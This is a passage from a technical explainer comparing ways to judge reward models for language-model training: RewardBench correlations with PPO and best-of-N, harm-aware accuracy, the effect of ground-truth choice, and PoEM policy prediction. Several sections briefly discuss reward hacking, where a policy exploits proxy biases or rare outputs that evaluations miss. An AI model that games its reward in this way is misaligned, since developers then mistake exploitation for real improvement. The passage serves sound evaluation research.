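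Sampling the test answers from the policy's own model did not clearly improve the correlation. For PPO, it rose from 0.61 with RewardBench's original answers to 0.65, but for best-of-N it fell from 0.75 to 0.64. Resampling the answers changed these figures by about 0.04.

The choice of prompts mattered more for PPO. The correlation with PPO results steadily weakened as Wen and colleagues rewrote a larger share of the test prompts. Collecting five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO from 0.64 to 0.67, but had no significant advantage when the number of human comparisons was fixed.

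### Best-of-N results are easier to predict

The strongest evidence for accuracy as a measure of reward models comes from best-of-N. Malik and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model after supervised finetuning, and used each of 113 reward models to select one. Across seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and the quality of the selected answers was 0.87. This fits the theorem that best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores. They chose a fairly weak model because stronger models' answers were so often all correct that the choice among them made little difference.

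Frick and colleagues (2024) also found that accuracy was the best predictor among the measures they compared, using people's votes on the trained models. However, they trained these models with DPO, which uses only which answer is better, so the size of the reward gaps has no effect, as with best-of-N. Accuracy could still be a weaker predictor for PPO, where the gaps determine the advantages.

Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same Tulu model with each of 17 reward models. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The table gives the range of results for each group of reward models. The last two columns use different sets of tests, so only numbers in the same column are comparable.

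| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Result after PPO | Result with best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu models, with matching training prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 |
| Three built on Tulu, but trained on reversed preferences | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 | 20.8 to 49.8 |
| Two built on Tulu, but trained on other prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 | 49.2 to 50.0 |
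| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 | 54.7 to 56.4 |

The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and performed best in best-of-16 sampling, but PPO with them barely improved the policy. The difference in lineage is small, since Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same pretrained model and differ only in later training. A weaker KL penalty did not close the gap. The team therefore advises developers to use the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to train their own from a model related to the policy.

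The experiment used only one initial policy and does not show why lineage matters. Razin and colleagues found that Pythia-1B did best when trained with a reward model built on Gemma, so a shared lineage is not always necessary.

The range of reward models in a study can reverse its conclusion. Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and PPO result is 0.72. Without the three trained on reversed preferences, it is −0.72. Among the nine in the first row, benchmark scores differ by 19 points but PPO results by 1.2. A benchmark can therefore identify very bad reward models, but it gives little help in choosing among decent ones for PPO.

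### Forgiving harmless mistakes

Shang and colleagues tried to improve accuracy by leaving out errors that their theory considers harmless. Each item in a preference dataset $S$ has a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and one or more rejected answers $y^-_1,\dots,y^-_K$. Let $\bar V_{\mathrm P}(x)$ be the average proxy reward of a few answers that the policy gives to the prompt. Harm-aware accuracy is the share of items for which

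$$\max_k r_{\mathrm P}(x,y^-_k) < \max\big\{r_{\mathrm P}(x,y^+),\,\bar V_{\mathrm P}(x)\big\}.$$

Plain accuracy compares the rejected answer's reward only with $r_{\mathrm P}(x,y^+)$, the preferred answer's reward. Suppose the policy's own answers average 0.5, and the reward model gives 0.2 to the preferred answer and 0.3 to the rejected one. Plain accuracy counts this as an error. Harm-aware accuracy doesn't, because 0.3 is below 0.5 and training will generally make the rejected answer less likely. If the rejected answer scored 0.6, both measures would count an error.

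This rule can be too lenient. If the preferred answer is excellent, a score of 0.2 makes training discourage it, but harm-aware accuracy does not count this harm. A reward model could also get a perfect result by scoring the policy's own answers above every answer in the dataset, even if it ranks none of the dataset's answers correctly.

A second variant gives more weight to items with answers that the policy is likely to write, because errors on improbable answers have little effect on training. Each item's weight is proportional to the product of

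$$\bar\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

over all its answers, where $|y|$ is the answer's length in tokens. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, and it prevents long answers from getting almost no weight. It also makes the weights much more even than the theory implies. If two 200-token answers have average token probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the first is about $7\times10^{15}$ times as likely, but its factor in the weight is only 1.2 times as large.

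### A test with 13 reward models and four policies

To test these measures, the team trained four policies with RLOO on about 9,800 UltraFeedback prompts, using 13 public reward models and repeating each run three times. ArmoRM served as the ground truth. They measured regret as the percentage of the best available gain that a developer loses by choosing the reward model with the highest accuracy:

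$$100\cdot\frac{R_{\mathrm{best}}-R_{\mathrm{chosen}}}{R_{\mathrm{best}}}.$$

Here $R$ is the increase in ground truth reward. The following table gives Spearman correlations and regret, calculated from their published results. The first two measures use answers to the training prompts, and the third is plain accuracy on RewardBench 2.

| Policy | Plain: correlation | Harm-aware: correlation | RewardBench 2: correlation | Plain: regret | Harm-aware: regret | RewardBench 2: regret |
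|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.13 | 0.29 | −0.24 | 26% | 0% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | −0.11 | 0.39 | −0.40 | 18% | 0% | 24% |
| OLMo-2-1B-SFT | −0.21 | −0.19 | −0.89 | 16% | 22% | 25% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 3% | 3% | 6% |

Harm-aware accuracy does better for the two Llama policies, but every correlation on the training prompts is below 0.4. With 13 reward models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant. The new measure makes almost no difference for the Qwen policy, a pretrained model without further training. That policy's answers seem to score so low that their average rarely exceeds the score of a rejected answer. Weighting by probability does not consistently help.

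The fall in regret to zero depends on very few comparisons. For both Llama policies, plain accuracy selected OffsetBias-RM-8B, while harm-aware accuracy selected GRM-Llama3.2-3B, which happened to be the best teacher. GRM's lead in harm-aware accuracy was two prompts out of 500 for the larger policy and four for the smaller one. For OLMo, the same switch was decided by one prompt and increased regret.

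Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was a worse guide for all four policies. Choosing by this accuracy gave every policy the same reward model, which was the worst of the 13 for OLMo. Evaluating reward models on the training prompts therefore matters, as Wen and colleagues also found for PPO.

The same reward model can train one policy well and another badly. InternLM2-1.8B-Reward agreed with the ground truth on 82.8% of the comparisons and was the best teacher for OLMo. But training Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with it lowered ground truth reward by 1.95, while the other 12 reward models raised it by 0.35 to 0.46. A GPT-4 judge preferred the resulting policy's answers to those of the initial policy less than 1% of the time. Harm-aware accuracy for this combination was 85.0%, so it did not predict the failure. RewardBench 2 did rate this reward model poorly, but it rated RM-Gemma-2B even lower, and RM-Gemma-2B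 was the second-best teacher for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

### How the choice of ground truth affects the results

Most of these studies use another reward model as the ground truth. If that model shares a weakness with the proxies, such as a bias towards long answers, reward hacking looks like real improvement. Reward models similar to the ground-truth model also look accurate and seem to train policies well simply because their scores agree with its scores.

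Shang and colleagues repeated the experiment for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the ground truth. The correlation between plain accuracy and ground truth gain was 0.76, compared with −0.11 when ArmoRM was the ground truth. Five of the 13 reward models belonged to the same family as the new ground truth and were trained on the same data. These five had the five highest gains and four of the five highest accuracies.

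The team also asked a GPT model to compare the trained policies' answers with those of the initial policies. The ranking of reward models by the resulting win rates correlated with their ranking by ArmoRM's scores at 0.54 for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 0.79 for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and 0.83 for OLMo. Even a measure that predicted ArmoRM's scores perfectly would therefore make some errors in predicting the GPT model's judgements.

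Some results hold for both judges, such as the correlation of −0.89 for OLMo between RewardBench 2 accuracy and the trained policy's quality. But two AI judges may share biases, so their agreement does not replace human judgements like those Frick and colleagues collected.

### Predicting the trained policy from existing ones

Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, try to predict the trained policy itself instead of giving the reward model a score. Their method uses policies $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$ that developers have already trained from the same initial policy with other rewards $r_1,\dots,r_n$. If the new reward is a weighted sum $\sum_k\alpha_k r_k$, the closed-form optimum of the KL-penalised objective gives the new optimal policy:

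$$\pi\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\cdot\Big(\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big)^{\alpha_1}\cdots\Big(\frac{\pi_n}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big)^{\alpha_n}.$$

In practice the method applies this formula to one token at a time, which is an approximation. The developer can then sample answers from the combined policy without training it.

New rewards are seldom exact sums of old ones, so the team fits the weights. They score a small calibration set of answers with the new reward model and calculate each policy's log-ratio, $\phi_k=\log\pi_k-\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, for the same answers. After subtracting each prompt's average from all these numbers, they use linear regression to predict the new rewards from the log-ratios. The coverage score measures the fit on calibration prompts that they set aside:

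$$\mathrm{Cov} = 1-\frac{\sum\big(\tilde r-\lambda\sum_k\hat\alpha_k\tilde\phi_k\big)^2}{\sum\tilde r^2}.$$

Tildes mark values with the prompt average subtracted, $\hat\alpha_k$ are the fitted weights, and the outer sums run over the answers. A coverage of 1 means the existing policies account for all the variation in reward among answers to the same prompt.

In the main test with a learned reward model, the team predicted the result of training Qwen3-0.6B on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B by combining five policies trained on smaller reward models from the same family. The combination achieved the full reward gain of the actual training run. On 325 of 347 prompts, its output distribution was closer to the trained policy's than a second training run's was, even though that run used the same reward model.

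This was close to the best case, because the smaller reward models had the same training data as the large one. With nine policies trained on reward models from other groups, the combination achieved 60% of the gain, less than the 70% from best-of-16.

Coverage helped identify which predictions to trust. In 50 tests on three sets of policies, the team predicted each policy from the others in its set. They counted a prediction as a failure if it achieved less than half the reward gain and was no closer to the trained policy than the initial policy was. Three of the 23 predictions with high coverage failed, compared with 15 of the 27 with low coverage. All three high-coverage failures involved policies trained with DPO. In another set of policies, predictions achieved more than half the gain despite near-zero coverage.

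Training the existing policies takes the most work. In the Skywork test, the reward model scored about 59,000 answers in each of these training runs, compared with roughly 6,000 for the calibration set. The method therefore saves effort only if developers reuse the same policies for many new rewards or if the new reward takes a lot of compute to evaluate. Sampling from the combined policy also requires running all the existing policies at once.

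PoEM predicts what answers a policy will learn to give when trained on a reward model, but someone still has to judge whether those answers are good. It may also miss the rare errors that matter most for reward hacking. In the earlier example of full optimisation, an output with an initial probability of one in 10,000 came to dominate the policy's outputs. If the existing policies produce such an output with the same probability, there is a 55% chance that a calibration set of 6,000 answers doesn't include it. Hamidieh and colleagues acknowledge that an exploit missing from the calibration set can make the prediction badly wrong without lowering coverage.

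### What to measure for a particular policy

A developer who already has an initial policy and a set of training prompts can use them to test reward models instead of relying on a leaderboard. The table compares the main options.

| Measure | Cost for 500 prompts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy accuracy on the training prompts | 1,000 sampled answers and 500 human comparisons | Using the training prompts helps; sampling answers from the policy has not clearly helped |
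| Reward variance | 5,000 sampled answers, no human labels | Predicts proxy reward gain well, but ground truth gain only weakly by itself |
| Harm-aware accuracy | 5,000 sampled answers and 500 human comparisons | Better than plain accuracy for two of four policies |
| Short trial runs | Part of a training run and new human judgements for each reward model | No systematic test in these studies |

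Sampling takes little compute compared with training. Each full training run by Shang and colleagues generated about 78,000 answers, so generating 5,000 samples takes about 6% as much compute, and the same samples can be reused for every candidate reward model. They can also provide the comparisons for on-policy accuracy, the reward variance and the average used in harm-aware accuracy. Averaging accuracy with variance, which usually worked best for Razin and colleagues, therefore requires no extra samples.

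The number of human labels limits the precision of an accuracy estimate more than computing time does. With 500 comparisons and an accuracy near 80%, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points, and halving it takes four times as many labels. The 13 reward models Shang and colleagues tested had accuracies between 77.8% and 86.4%, so many of the differences between adjacently ranked models could be due to chance.

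A short trial run tests the reward model, the policy and the training algorithm together, including interactions that no formula captures. It could reveal slow learning or an early collapse, but not what happens later. A reward model that leads at first may soon fall behind, as some did in the Pythia experiments.

Trial runs a tenth of the usual length for 13 candidates would take as much training as 1.3 full runs. The human judgements would cost more, because each trial produces a different policy whose answers must be judged separately. At 500 comparisons per policy, the total is 6,500, whereas a single set of 500 is enough to measure the accuracy of all 13 reward models. Trial runs therefore make most sense for the few candidates that remain after less demanding tests.
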